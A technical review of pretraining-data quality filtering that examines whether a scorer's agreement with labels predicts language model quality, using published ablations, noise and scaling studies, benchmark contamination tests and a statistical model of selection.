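A fixed cutoff can also fail by rejecting too many pages. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025), in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, ran the English FineWeb-Edu scorer on 10,000 Portuguese pages that GPT-4o had rated. At a cutoff of 3, it had a precision of 0.45, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.48. If these are averages over kept and discarded pages, a scorer that rejected everything would get about the same results when one page in eleven is good. The scorer may have given low scores to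 Portuguese pages in general, in which case its F1 is weak evidence of how well it ranked them. A new scorer, trained on 110,000 Portuguese ratings, reached an F1 of 0.77. Almeida and colleagues did not train a language model on each scorer's selection, so they did not test whether this large difference in accuracy affects the resulting model. The difference among AlOtaibi and colleagues' Arabic classifiers was not tested this way either.

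### Did the better raters in JQL select better data?

Ali and colleagues ran one such comparison, in Spanish. They trained one small scorer to copy Gemma's ratings and another to copy those of Llama-3.3-70B, which had a much higher F1 than Gemma. They then kept the 30% of pages that each scorer rated highest and trained a model with 2 billion parameters on each selection. The two models performed almost equally well on translated versions of MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. Ali and colleagues conclude that ranking matters much more than classification accuracy for selecting data.

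The experiment supports half of that conclusion. Gemma's low F1 did no harm once each scorer had its own cutoff, as one would expect if the low F1 came mostly from a shift in the scale. But the experiment can't show that better ranking gives better data, because the two scorers ranked pages about equally well. Their average correlations with the human ratings, over 35 languages, were both about 0.72. Equally good rankings would be expected to produce equally good language models whether ranking accuracy is important or is irrelevant above some minimum. Including a poor ranker would have made the comparison more useful. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model the researchers tried, agreed with people far less than the others did, but they dropped it as a rater without training a language model on its choices.

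A third selection did better than both of the others. It kept only the pages that passed the cutoffs of all three scorers, which were based on Gemma, Llama and Mistral. Ali and colleagues attribute the gain to consensus, which should cancel out some of each rater's quirks. However, requiring pages to pass three cutoffs instead of one also made the selection stricter. In their main experiments, a stricter cutoff generally gave better models, so the strictness could explain some or all of the gain.

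Ali and colleagues used rank correlation to design the rest of the pipeline, including to choose among three embedding networks. Training the network along with the small scorer gave a lower correlation than leaving the network frozen. Adding labels helped until there were about 500,000. Letting the scorer read up to 8,192 tokens of a page instead of the first 512 raised its average correlation by about 7 points. Any of these changes would make a good experiment on accuracy, since the labels stay the same and only how closely the scorer copies them changes. The finished pipeline beat a set of hand-written rules by about 7% on average at the stricter cutoff, but this result doesn't show which of the improvements in correlation helped the trained models.

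### Reflection's comparison of four scorers

The strongest evidence that accuracy predicts model quality comes from the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which describes how Reflection AI chose a scorer for Beam, the model it unveiled in October 2026 (Forlini, 2026). Unlike the FineWeb and JQL teams, Reflection's developers compared scorers with very different levels of agreement and trained language models on the results.

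The developers started with two public scorers, the fastText classifier from *DataComp-LM* and the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Both did poorly on a set of pages that Reflection's staff had labeled by hand, so the developers built their own. They prompted a strong language model to decide whether to keep each page, and checked its decisions against the hand-labeled set. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.82. If half the pages were good, that would mean agreement on 91% of all pages.

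The judge then labeled several hundred thousand pages from a sample of 522 million. The developers kept part of this training set representative of the web and added extra pages in rare formats, as well as pages that an earlier classifier had scored in the middle or upper range. They trained two scorers on these labels, a fastText classifier and a small in-house classifier. This gave them four scorers to compare, and they gave each one three agreement tests:

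| Agreement test | DCLM fastText | FineWeb-Edu | Reflection fastText | Reflection in-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's keep-or-drop labels on ordinary web pages (ROC-AUC) | 0.595 | 0.664 | 0.850 | 0.949 |
| Hand-picked difficult pages (ROC-AUC) | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.913 |
| Ranking of about 100 pages (Spearman) | 0.017 | 0.371 | 0.687 | 0.878 |

The in-house scorer came first on all three tests and Reflection's fastText classifier came second. On the difficult pages, FineWeb-Edu did barely better than chance, and the DCLM classifier's ranking was almost unrelated to the reference ranking.

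The developers then ran data ablations, using each scorer to sort the same English web text into quality tiers. They repeated better tiers more often, on the same schedule for all four scorers. They trained models of several sizes on each version of the data and measured their loss on held-out web text.

### How Reflection measures compute efficiency

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so Reflection converts them into differences in compute. The developers first train a series of baseline models of increasing size and fit a curve to their results:

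L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss and C is the compute used in training. The constant c is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. The exponent b is negative, so the other term shrinks as compute grows.

Suppose that a model trained on different data reaches loss L with compute C. The developers read off the curve how much compute the baseline would need to reach the same loss, and divide by what the new model actually used:

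compute efficiency = (1/C) × ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

A value of 1.35 means that the baseline would need 35% more compute to do equally well. As an invented example, suppose that b is −0.1, c is 0.5, the baseline's loss is 0.700 and the new model's loss is 0.694. The part of the loss above c has fallen from 0.200 to 0.194, a ratio of 0.97, so the compute efficiency is 0.97^(−10), or about 1.36. With an exponent like this, reducing the loss by less than 1% has the same effect as using about a third more compute, so a large gain in compute efficiency does not necessarily mean a large change in what the model can do.

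The conversion also amplifies noise. Reflection treats a change in compute efficiency as real only if it exceeds 5%, its estimate of the variation from random starting points and data sampling. The developers also average over model sizes, because an improvement that appears only in the smallest models may not hold in larger ones.

With the DCLM classifier as the baseline, the in-house scorer had an average compute efficiency of 1.35 on general web text, well above the noise. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says the four scorers ranked in the same order in the agreement tests and the ablation, and cites this to support using the tests in place of ablations, which take more compute. Its warning that agreement need not predict efficiency still applies to other scorers and labels, and there are several reasons to think this comparison favored the tests.

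### How much the matching order means

All three agreement tests rank the in-house scorer first and Reflection's fastText classifier second, but the order of the other two varies. FineWeb-Edu beats the DCLM classifier on ordinary pages and on the ranking, but loses to it on the difficult pages. Whichever of the two selected better data, at least one test ranked them in the wrong order. If agreement were unrelated to data quality, there would still be a one in twelve chance that the in-house scorer placed first on data quality and the fastText classifier second.

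The tests also favored Reflection's scorers, because two of the four had been trained on the same kind of labels as the tests used. On ordinary web pages, the reference labels came from the same judge whose labels those two scorers were trained to copy, while the public scorers were trained on different labels. Based on the counts in FineWeb-Edu's model card, its scorer has a ROC-AUC of about 0.94 for identifying pages that Llama rated 3 or higher. This is close to the in-house scorer's 0.949 on its own judge's labels, although the pages and labels differ too much for a strict comparison. FineWeb-Edu's 0.664 in Reflection's test therefore comes from the difference between Llama's ratings of educational value and the Reflection judge's ratings of whether a page is worth keeping, not from a failure to copy its training labels.

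So the gain of 1.35 over the DCLM classifier combines the effects of new labels and more accurate copying of them. Li and colleagues had already found that changing the labels can greatly change a model's quality.

The two Reflection scorers allow a cleaner comparison because they learned from the same labels. One copied the labels better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.949 against 0.850, and according to the report it also did better in the data ablation. This is close to the experiment missing from both *DataComp-LM* and the FineWeb paper, which would raise a scorer's accuracy on a fixed set of labels and test whether the trained model improves too. However, this is only one pair, and the scorers differ in kind as well as in accuracy. A word-count classifier may misjudge whole topics or formats, so the pattern of its mistakes could matter as much as its ROC-AUC.

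Both scorers also depend on the judge being right about which pages are useful, and so do other parts of Reflection's pipeline. To choose hand-written rules, the developers had a language model rate a sample of thousands of pages in each subject area from 0 to 4. They then calculated each rule's efficiency as

(average rating of what remains − average rating before) / share of tokens removed.

A rule that removes 20% of the tokens and raises the average rating from 1.5 to 1.7 has an efficiency of 1, while removing pages at random has an expected efficiency of 0. Staff looked at what each leading rule would delete before adopting it. Without this check, a rule would look efficient if it deleted a kind of useful page that the judge undervalued.

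### Ranking the whole range instead of making one cut

Most scorers are used with a single cutoff, so they only have to put each page on the correct side of it. Reflection's schedule repeats pages according to their tier, so its scorers also have to rank the pages correctly throughout the range that the developers keep. For Beam itself, that range was the top 45% of English web tokens.

ROC-AUC and rank correlation suit this use better than F1 at one cutoff, because both reward correct ordering across the whole range. The public scorers were at a disadvantage in this comparison. Li and colleagues used theirs to pick out the top 10% of a pool, and Penedo and colleagues tuned theirs for a cutoff that only about 8% of pages passed. On the FineWeb-Edu test pages, 31% had a rounded score of 2 or more, so keeping 45% would mean choosing among pages that score about 1. Neither team had reason to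 make its scorer reliable for those pages. The gap between the public scorers and Reflection's might have been smaller if the comparison had used a single strict cutoff.

### The choice of web text as the yardstick

Reflection's main result is about how well a model predicts general web text, and a scorer can do badly by that measure while raising benchmark scores. For example, FineWeb-Edu's educational filter raised ARC from 46% to 57%, but it would look worse than no educational filter if judged by loss on web text. Penedo and colleagues tested their models on Paloma, a collection of texts from many different sources. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code, but the model trained on FineWeb without the educational filter was generally better at predicting ordinary web crawls and text from Reddit and 4chan.

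The DCLM classifier may have done poorly in Reflection's evaluation for a similar reason. It favors text that resembles instructions and explanations, and it did very well on CORE, which consists largely of questions to answer. Reflection measured the same classifier's effect on predicting general web text. Training on a narrower range of explanatory text prepares a model less well for that task, so both results can be correct.

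## How the measure of model quality changes the answer

A weak correlation between scorers' accuracy and model quality can come from the scorers or from how researchers evaluate the models. Chance variation between training runs hides real differences. Even without that variation, a different benchmark or a larger training budget can change which scorer looks best.

### Chance differences between training runs

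Training runs on the same data differ because each model starts from random weights and is trained on the documents in a random order. Both depend on a number called the seed. If a filter keeps more text than the run uses, the training documents are also a random sample of those the filter kept.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *DataDecide* by training models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 datasets, with three seeds for each combination. Several of the datasets came from applying the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers at different cutoffs. On most of the ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the billion-parameter models' scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points for some datasets. If two models trained on different datasets each had a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between their scores would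 have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points from chance alone, though averaging over many benchmarks reduces this variation.

Noise of this kind weakens a correlation, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. On average,

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the accuracy scores × reliability of the model scores)

Reliability is the share of the variance in a set of measurements that comes from real differences rather than chance. The formula assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated to each other and to the true values.

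As an invented example, suppose that the true correlation between scorers' ROC-AUC and model quality is 0.8. The scorers' true ROC-AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.03, and testing them on a few hundred pages adds error with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the reliability of the measured ROC-AUCs is 0.03² / (0.03² + 0.02²) = 0.69. The models' true benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and training noise adds error with the same standard deviation, so their reliability is 0.5. The expected correlation between the measured values is 0.8 × √(0.69 × 0.5) = 0.47, and R² falls from 0.64 to 0.22. Training three models per scorer and averaging their scores would raise the expected correlation to 0.58.

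Attenuation could therefore have hidden a fairly strong relationship in the human study by Li and colleagues, but there may also have been no relationship. Attenuation is a poor explanation for why AskLLM had high agreement but produced a worse model, because it weakens a correlation without reversing it.

Repeated runs can detect smaller differences. Yu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Details*, trained at least ten models for each filter they tried on image-text pairs. Among models trained with the same filter, the average score on 38 tasks had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 points. Removing images with nearly the same meaning raised that average from 35.3% to 35.9%. With ten runs each, this gain is about four times its standard error, but with one run each, the better dataset would have scored lower about one time in ten. Yu and colleagues also tried a stronger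 CLIP model as the scorer and found that it filtered no better, as Fang and colleagues had found with other CLIP models. The repeated runs make chance a less likely explanation for the stronger model's lack of improvement.

### Whether small models rank datasets correctly

Researchers usually compare scorers by training small models, then assume the ranking holds for large ones. Li and colleagues tested this assumption with ten ways of curating data, comparing results at three smaller model sizes with results at 6.9 billion parameters.

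| Smaller model | Share of the 6.9-billion run's compute | Correlation with its results (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 412 million parameters | 1/285 | 0.838 |
| 1.4 billion | 1/24 | 0.956 |
| 2.8 billion | 1/6 | 0.982 |

The models in the human study had 1.4 billion parameters, so their small size probably doesn't explain why accuracy failed to predict quality. But even with a correlation of 0.956 across ten methods, those with similar scores can end up in the wrong order, and most of the fastText filters in that study had similar scores.

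Magnusson and colleagues tested how often small models can be used to identify the better of two datasets. They trained three models with one billion parameters each on every dataset, and counted the dataset with the higher average score as the better one. Scores from single models with 150 million parameters gave the same order for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 were ranked in the wrong order. The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting curves to models of several sizes and extrapolating, but none did better for the same compute.

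How well small models predict the ranking of datasets depends heavily on the benchmark. Models trained with a hundred-thousandth of the compute could predict the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of simpler science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, predictions were hardly better than chance until the researchers used partly trained versions of the billion-parameter models. Magnusson and colleagues explain such differences by comparing noise, the variation between seeds, with spread, the variation between datasets. MMLU works well because its noise is low, and ARC Easy because its spread is wide. *Signal and Noise* (2025) turns the same idea into a ratio that researchers can use to choose benchmarks before comparing datasets.

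How researchers score the answers also matters. A small model may solve almost no programming problems whatever its training data, but still give the correct solutions a higher probability after training on better data. When Magnusson and colleagues used that probability instead of accuracy for the small models, they could predict about 80% of comparisons on two programming benchmarks, up from little better than chance. The change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

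Small runs can also mislead because a dataset's advantage may change with scale. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the performance curves of two datasets cross as models grew, although they found it hard to tell true crossings from noise. Yu and colleagues got inconsistent results when they applied filters developed on one pool of image-text pairs to a larger pool.

### Benchmarks that resemble the selected text

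Using more seeds and larger models does not correct for a benchmark that favors one scorer. Question-answering benchmarks may favor the DCLM classifier, which was trained on questions and instructions paired with answers.

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested how classifiers rank benchmark questions. They took 15 questions from MMLU, 10 from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 10 from GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They wrote each question as a document with its solution and any answer choices, and hid these 35 documents among 99,965 web pages from FineWeb. Then they ranked all 100,000 documents with four quality classifiers.

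The DCLM classifier placed every MMLU and GSM8K question in its top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the test questions high, while the classifier built by Godey and colleagues did not particularly favor them. If test questions have leaked onto the web, keeping only the top 5% of documents by DCLM score makes those questions about 20 times as common in the training data. The 10% cutoff that Li and colleagues used would make them about 10 times as common.

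A filter can therefore raise benchmark scores in two ways. It can select leaked benchmark questions, which the model may memorize, or other text in a similar style, which may teach the model to answer questions better. Only the first is cheating, but both give the filter an advantage on the benchmark over one that selects good text of other kinds.

Some evidence points to leaked questions. Godey and colleagues found 24% of MMLU's questions word for word in the training data of OLMo-2, an open model whose developers used DCLM's data, compared with 1% for the earlier OLMo-1. OLMo-2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the questions found in its training data than on the rest. But Godey and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter model, trained on different data, had the same gap, and Mistral's model had a gap of 5.4 points. Those questions may be easier, or the other models'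 training data may also contain them.

To test the effect of leaks, Li and colleagues searched their filtered data for pages containing an MMLU or HellaSwag question with at least one of its answer options, deleted the matching text, and trained a new 6.9-billion-parameter model. It scored slightly higher than the model trained with that text included, with 52.7% instead of 51.8% on MMLU and 78.4% instead of 77.9% on HellaSwag. The search could have missed reworded questions, but leaks probably don't explain much of the classifier's success on these two benchmarks, and similar style is a more likely explanation.

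### Selecting for good writing instead

Godey and colleagues wanted a filter that didn't favor benchmark-like text. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rate 500,000 French and English documents as low, medium or high quality. The criteria were accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness, with no special emphasis on education. A small classifier trained on these ratings matched them on 81% of test documents.

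The first comparison used models with 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 50 billion tokens. The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on the 10% of English text that the paper's classifier scored highest had the two best averages on five benchmarks, ahead of the model trained on unfiltered text. So at this scale, selecting for general quality did not hurt benchmark scores.

The full-sized models did worse than their competitors in English. Pepper, an 8-billion-parameter version, averaged 68% on six English benchmarks, compared with 78% for OLMo-2 7B and 77% for Llama 3.1 8B. In French it averaged 66%, level with Llama and well above OLMo-2.

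Godey and colleagues then tested the models' writing. They took 600 to 800 documents from each of four collections, cut each document off partway through, and had the models continue it. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to rate the results for grammar, coherence, realism, originality and style. Pepper did best on both French collections. It also beat OLMo-2 and Llama 3.1 at continuing scientific abstracts, although it scored lower on science benchmarks.

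This gap between benchmark scores and judged writing doesn't isolate the effect of the filter. Llama 3.1 trained on nearly four times as many tokens as Pepper, and much of Pepper's training text was French. Godey and colleagues also list technical choices that may have lowered their scores, though they doubt these mattered much. The writing test is also biased, because a closely related Llama model had supplied the quality ratings, and both prompts included coherence and grammar as criteria. The test may therefore favor Godey and colleagues' classifier, just as question-answering benchmarks favor the DCLM classifier.

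A further experiment does show that benchmark scores and writing quality can move in opposite directions. Godey and colleagues deliberately added benchmark test questions to the last stage of training. The 8-billion-parameter model's English average rose from 68% to 74%, and its MMLU score from 52% to 65%. When they judged the writing of models trained with up to 50% test questions, the ratings for coherence, style and originality each fell by about half a point on a five-point scale.

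### How a larger budget can make filtering unnecessary

A developer with little compute can train on only a small part of the web, so it makes sense to pick the best part. With enough compute, the developer can train on the selected text many times, but the model learns less from each repeat, so the discarded pages become more valuable.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, researchers at Stanford drew a random pool of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and filtered it in five ways. The loosest filter, which required a few common English words, kept 50% of the tokens. A set of rules modeled on the RefinedWeb dataset kept 13%, and the full DCLM procedure, including its classifier, kept 2%. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters for different lengths of time, repeating the text as needed, and measured the models' average loss on three other collections of text.

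The smallest model did better with four of the five filters than with the whole pool, even after 100 billion tokens of training. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the unfiltered pool than with any of the filters. Results on a few easy benchmarks were similar but noisier. The DCLM selection was only 2% of this pool, or about 14 million tokens, so models trained on it saw the same small amount of text repeatedly. The researchers therefore also tried 100 million tokens of DCLM text, and the whole pool still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

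Larger pools need much longer training before filtering stops helping. For a billion-parameter model, the researchers found how long it had to train on the whole pool to beat the best result that the RefinedWeb rules could give with any amount of training:

| Size of pool | Passes through the pool | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | about 1 | about 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion | about 3 | about 6 billion |
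| 10 billion | about 10 | about 100 billion |

When the pool grew 15-fold, the training needed grew about 150-fold. Larger models reached the crossing point in fewer passes. Extrapolating from a pool 24,000 times smaller, the researchers estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of the DataComp-LM pool would beat filtering with the RefinedWeb rules at about 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs so far. They expect filtering to remain important while compute is limited.

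They explain the effect of model size with a simplified linear model that can store only r independent patterns. If the patterns in the data have strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest, the avoidable loss is the sum of the squared strengths of those it can't store:

avoidable loss = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

Suppose that the useful patterns have strengths 3, 2 and 1, and the model has room for two. It misses only the weakest, so its loss from missing useful patterns is 1² = 1. If junk text adds a pattern of strength 2.5, the model stores that instead of the useful pattern of strength 2, and the loss rises to 2² + 1² = 5. A model with room for four patterns would store them all, so the junk would not increase this loss.

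This only works if the model can tell the junk from the useful text. A page with the wrong capital of France may look just like a page with the right one. For such cases, the researchers calculate how much a filter reduces the loss on a question with one correct answer:

reduction in loss = −log(p + (1 − p) × f/t)

Here p is the share of relevant text that supports the correct answer, t is the share of that text the filter keeps, and f is the share of the incorrect text it keeps. A filter that keeps 80% of the correct text and 20% of the incorrect text reduces the loss by 0.47 if half the relevant text is correct, but by only 0.04 if 95% is correct. In the second case, even a much more accurate filter would help little more. The researchers had a language model check web pages related to questions in four MMLU subjects, and far more pages supported the correct answer than contradicted it.

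### The best share to keep

Most developers work at budgets where filtering still helps, but the best share of documents to keep may change with scale. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a test that kept the scorer fixed and varied how many of its twenty quality tiers were used. The developers sampled evenly from the tiers they kept, so keeping fewer meant repeating documents more often. Keeping the top three tiers worked best for the smallest models, while keeping the top six worked best for the largest they tested. For Beam itself, which trained for much longer, they kept nine tiers, a judgment based on this trend because they had not tested the choice at full scale.

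*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a similar trend for BETR, the method that favors documents resembling benchmark questions. Keeping the top 3% worked best below 10²¹ operations, 10% around 10²², and 30% above 10²³. The best share grew much more slowly when the researchers trained a model of fixed size on more tokens, which suggests that it depends more on model size than on training length.

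However, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* reports no clear trend across many model sizes, training lengths and cutoffs after accounting for noise. The paper suggests that the BETR result differs because it relies on extrapolation. The trend may therefore depend on the scorer, or be too weak to detect without many runs.

If the best share of pages to keep does grow with the budget, the same scorer can look good at one budget and poor at another, because at a larger budget it also has to rank average pages above bad ones.

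### What a sound test of a scorer requires

Researchers need enough runs to detect the differences they care about. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, a researcher needs eight runs per scorer for a 1-point difference to be twice its standard error. By Li and colleagues' estimates of training time, eight runs take about 1,900 H100 hours for models with 1.4 billion parameters, or about 200 hours for models with 412 million. Using the smaller models leaves compute for testing more scorers, but the researcher should repeat the comparison at two or more larger sizes to check whether the ranking changes.

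Every scorer should keep the same share of tokens, with the same amount of repetition, and researchers should repeat the comparison at several shares. This would separate the effect of a scorer's ranking quality from the effect of the cutoff.

The tests of model quality should not resemble the examples or criteria used to train any of the scorers. If a classifier was trained on questions and answers, the tests should go beyond question-answering benchmarks and measure, for example, loss on several kinds of text. If it was trained on a language model's ratings of writing quality, people or an unrelated model should judge the writing. Reflection's 1.35-fold gain on general web text would also need to be checked with other measures.

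## When accuracy should predict model quality: the mathematics of selection

The quality of the data a scorer selects depends on its accuracy, on how closely the labels match the documents' usefulness for training, and on which documents the scorer gets wrong. The more accurate of two scorers therefore may not select the better data, and this would be true even if researchers could measure model quality without noise or bias. A simple statistical model shows how much each factor matters.

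Each document in the pool has a score S, a reference label H and a usefulness U, all rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the pool. The correlation between score and label, ρ(S,H), stands in for held-out accuracy, and ρ(H,U) and ρ(S,U) are defined in the same way. We assume that the three variables are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and any two are related by a straight line plus random scatter. Real labels are often just "good" or "bad", so H is best thought of as the finer judgment behind the label.

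### The gain from keeping the top scorers

Suppose the developer keeps the share α of documents with the highest scores, so that the cutoff z has an area of α to its right under the bell curve. Because the relation between score and usefulness is a straight line,

U = ρ(S,U) × S + noise

The noise averages zero at every score, so the average usefulness of the kept documents is ρ(S,U) times their average score. If φ is the height of the bell curve, the average of all scores above z is φ(z)/α. This gives

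average usefulness of kept documents = ρ(S,U) × φ(z)/α

The average for the whole pool is 0, so this is also the gain over choosing at random, in standard deviations of usefulness. To keep the top 10%, the developer sets z at 1.28, where the curve has a height of 0.1755, so the factor φ(z)/α is 1.755. A perfect scorer would gain 1.755 standard deviations, and one with ρ(S,U) = 0.4 would gain 0.70.

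Animal and plant breeders have long used this result. They can't see the genetic value that a parent passes on, so they choose parents by something they can measure, such as body weight. *Short-Term Selection Response* (Walsh, 2023) gives the expected improvement as intensity × accuracy × spread. Intensity is φ(z)/α, accuracy is the correlation between the measurement and the genetic value, and spread is the standard deviation of the genetic values, which here equals 1. Intensity grows slowly as selection gets stricter. Walsh lists 0.798 for keeping half the population, 1.400 for 20%, 2.063 for 5% and 2.665 for 1%. Keeping 1% of documents instead of 10% therefore raises the expected improvement by only about 50%.

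At a given retention rate, then, the only property of the scorer that affects the gain is ρ(S,U). Tests against labels measure ρ(S,H) instead.

### What agreement with labels leaves open

To see how the two are related, split the score and the usefulness into a part that follows the label and a remainder:

S = ρ(S,H) × H + √(1 − ρ(S,H)²) × E

U = ρ(H,U) × H + √(1 − ρ(H,U)²) × V

E is the scorer's error, and V is the part of usefulness that the label misses. Both have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated with H. If r is the correlation between E and V, multiplying the two equations and averaging over the pool gives

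ρ(S,U) = ρ(S,H)ρ(H,U) + r × √((1 − ρ(S,H)²)(1 − ρ(H,U)²))

Statisticians call r the partial correlation of S and U given H, and the blog post *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* presents the same relation solved for r. Since r can be anywhere from −1 to 1, knowing the scorer's accuracy only puts limits on ρ(S,U):

ρ(S,H)ρ(H,U) ± √((1 − ρ(S,H)²)(1 − ρ(H,U)²))

These limits can be wide. If the labels correlate only weakly with usefulness, with ρ(H,U) = 0.3, and the scorer reproduces the labels well, with ρ(S,H) = 0.8, the scorer's correlation with usefulness could be anything from −0.33 to 0.81. The scorer might therefore select worse text than a random draw.

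*Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) works out how strong two correlations must be to guarantee a given level for the third. By the formula above, a scorer is certain to do better than chance only if ρ(S,H)² + ρ(H,U)² is greater than 1. If ρ(H,U) is 0.3, ρ(S,H) must be above 0.95.

Such bad luck is unlikely if the variables have no special relationship. *When is correlation transitive?*, an online post, points out that when two of the correlations among three variables are positive, the third tends to be positive too, even where nothing guarantees it. But scorers' errors are not random. A word-count classifier that overrates one format will do so across the whole pool, and r will be positive if documents in that format are more useful than their labels suggest and negative if they are less useful.

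### When the less accurate scorer wins

If a scorer's errors are unrelated to usefulness once the label is known, then r = 0 and ρ(S,U) = ρ(S,H) × ρ(H,U). When such scorers share the same labels and ρ(H,U) is positive, ranking them by accuracy also ranks them by the usefulness of the data they select.

The invented example below keeps ρ(H,U) at 0.3 and selects the top 10% of documents:

| Scorer | ρ(S,H) | r | ρ(S,U) | Gain in usefulness |
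|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, random errors | 0.8 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Less accurate, random errors | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Less accurate, errors favor useful documents | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The third scorer disagrees with the labels as much as the second, but it tends to overrate documents that are more useful than their labels indicate, so it gains much more than the accurate scorer. An r of only 0.11 would be enough for the less accurate scorer to match the accurate one.

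Better labels make such a reversal harder. If ρ(H,U) were 0.9, the less accurate scorer would need an r of about 0.72 to match the more accurate one, which would be very unlikely unless someone had designed the scorer that way. Most labels are still not good enough to guarantee that the more accurate scorer wins. For a scorer with ρ(S,H) = 0.8 to beat one with 0.5 whatever their errors, ρ(H,U) would have to be about 0.98.

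Improving the labels can also increase the gain more than improving the scorer. With random errors, a scorer that copied the labels perfectly would raise the gain in this example from 0.42 to 0.53 standard deviations. Keeping the scorer's accuracy at 0.8 but using labels with ρ(H,U) = 0.4 would raise it to 0.56.

In the *DataComp-LM* human study, the labels may have been only loosely related to U, and the scorers' errors may have been systematic. The errors of Reflection's two scorers, both trained on the same labels, may have been closer to random. These interpretations are tentative because nobody has measured ρ(H,U) or r in either case.

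### Equal ROC-AUC, different selections

If S and U are jointly normal, the scorer with the higher ρ(S,U) is better at every cutoff. With real scores, which scorer is better can depend on the cutoff, even when both have the same ROC-AUC.

Suppose that a pool has five useful documents (u) and five useless ones (n), and that two scorers rank them as follows, from highest score to lowest:

First scorer: u u n n n u u n u n

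Second scorer: n n u u u u u n n n

In the first ranking, the five useful documents are above 5, 5, 2, 2 and 1 useless ones, and in the second each is above 3. Both scorers therefore put 15 of the 25 pairs in the correct order, an ROC-AUC of 0.60, but they select very different documents:

| Documents kept | Useful ones, first scorer | Useful ones, second scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Top 5 | 2 | 3 |
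| Top 7 | 4 | 5 |

A developer who keeps a fifth of the pool should choose the first scorer, and one who keeps half should choose the second. The ROC-AUC here is already calculated from true usefulness rather than labels, so better labels would not solve the problem. Measuring precision among the documents the developer would keep would distinguish the two scorers.

### When a stricter cutoff lowers quality

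In the normal model, a stricter cutoff always raises the average usefulness of the kept documents if ρ(S,U) is positive. Gao (2021) found in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* that stricter filtering doesn't keep improving the trained model.

Gao followed OpenAI's method for GPT-3, including its partly random cutoff, and used a shallow classifier trained to tell OpenWebText2 from unfiltered Common Crawl. Gao created six training sets with increasingly strict filters, which discarded between 41% and 93% of documents. Gao drew on more raw text when the filter was stricter, so every set contained 40 GB and a shortage of text can't explain the results.

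Gao then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on each set and tested it on 13 tasks. Average accuracy first rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. Several tasks were too noisy to show a trend, but accuracy on most of the others also rose and then fell, peaking at different levels of filtering. On almost every task, the model trained on the most heavily filtered text was not the best.

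Gao suspects an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people optimize for it. In the "regressional" kind, which Gao suggests is at work here, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for whatever separates the proxy from the goal. The normal model already includes this effect. In the example, the top 10% of documents by the accurate scorer average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean in score, but only 0.42 in usefulness. This shortfall makes the gain in usefulness smaller than the gain in score, but it can't make the trained model worse as the cutoff rises. The decline must therefore have another cause as well. For example, the highest-scoring pages may be less useful than those just below them, or the selected pages may be less varied.

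Gao's second experiment suggests that strict filtering removes certain kinds of text. A separate classifier estimated how much of each filtered set resembled books rather than pages linked from Reddit. The share of book-like text stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then fell sharply. It should have risen with strictness if the filter favored good writing in general. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear earlier. Scores on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage of fiction, also fell, but only once the filter discarded about another 20% of the pool.

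The experiment used a single classifier, and Gao warns that the effect may not hold for other classifiers. The error bars account for the limited number of test questions but not for variation between training runs. Li and colleagues got better results from their own classifier when they kept 10% of documents than when they kept 20%, so there is no universal point at which filtering becomes too strict.

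### Why a document's value depends on the others

The selection formula also assumes that each document has a fixed usefulness, so a dataset's value is the sum of its documents' values. But a second copy of an excellent article adds much less than the first. Suppose two near-identical documents would each be worth 5 on their own, and a document on another subject would be worth 4. If asked to choose two, a scorer that predicts these values perfectly would pick the near-identical documents, although one of them and the third document would make a better pair. Experiments on diversity and topic mix give evidence on how much this matters for language models.

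Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, make the point precisely for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. They assume that the linear model is correct and that the noise in the outcomes is equally large everywhere. If the selected examples all count equally in training, the best rule keeps every example whose value

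xᵀ Σ⁻¹ Q Σ⁻¹ x

is above a cutoff. Here x is the example's list of features (each with an average of zero), Q specifies which errors matter, and Σ describes how much the features vary *among the examples that the rule keeps*. So an example's value depends on the final selection, and on how many examples the developer can afford.

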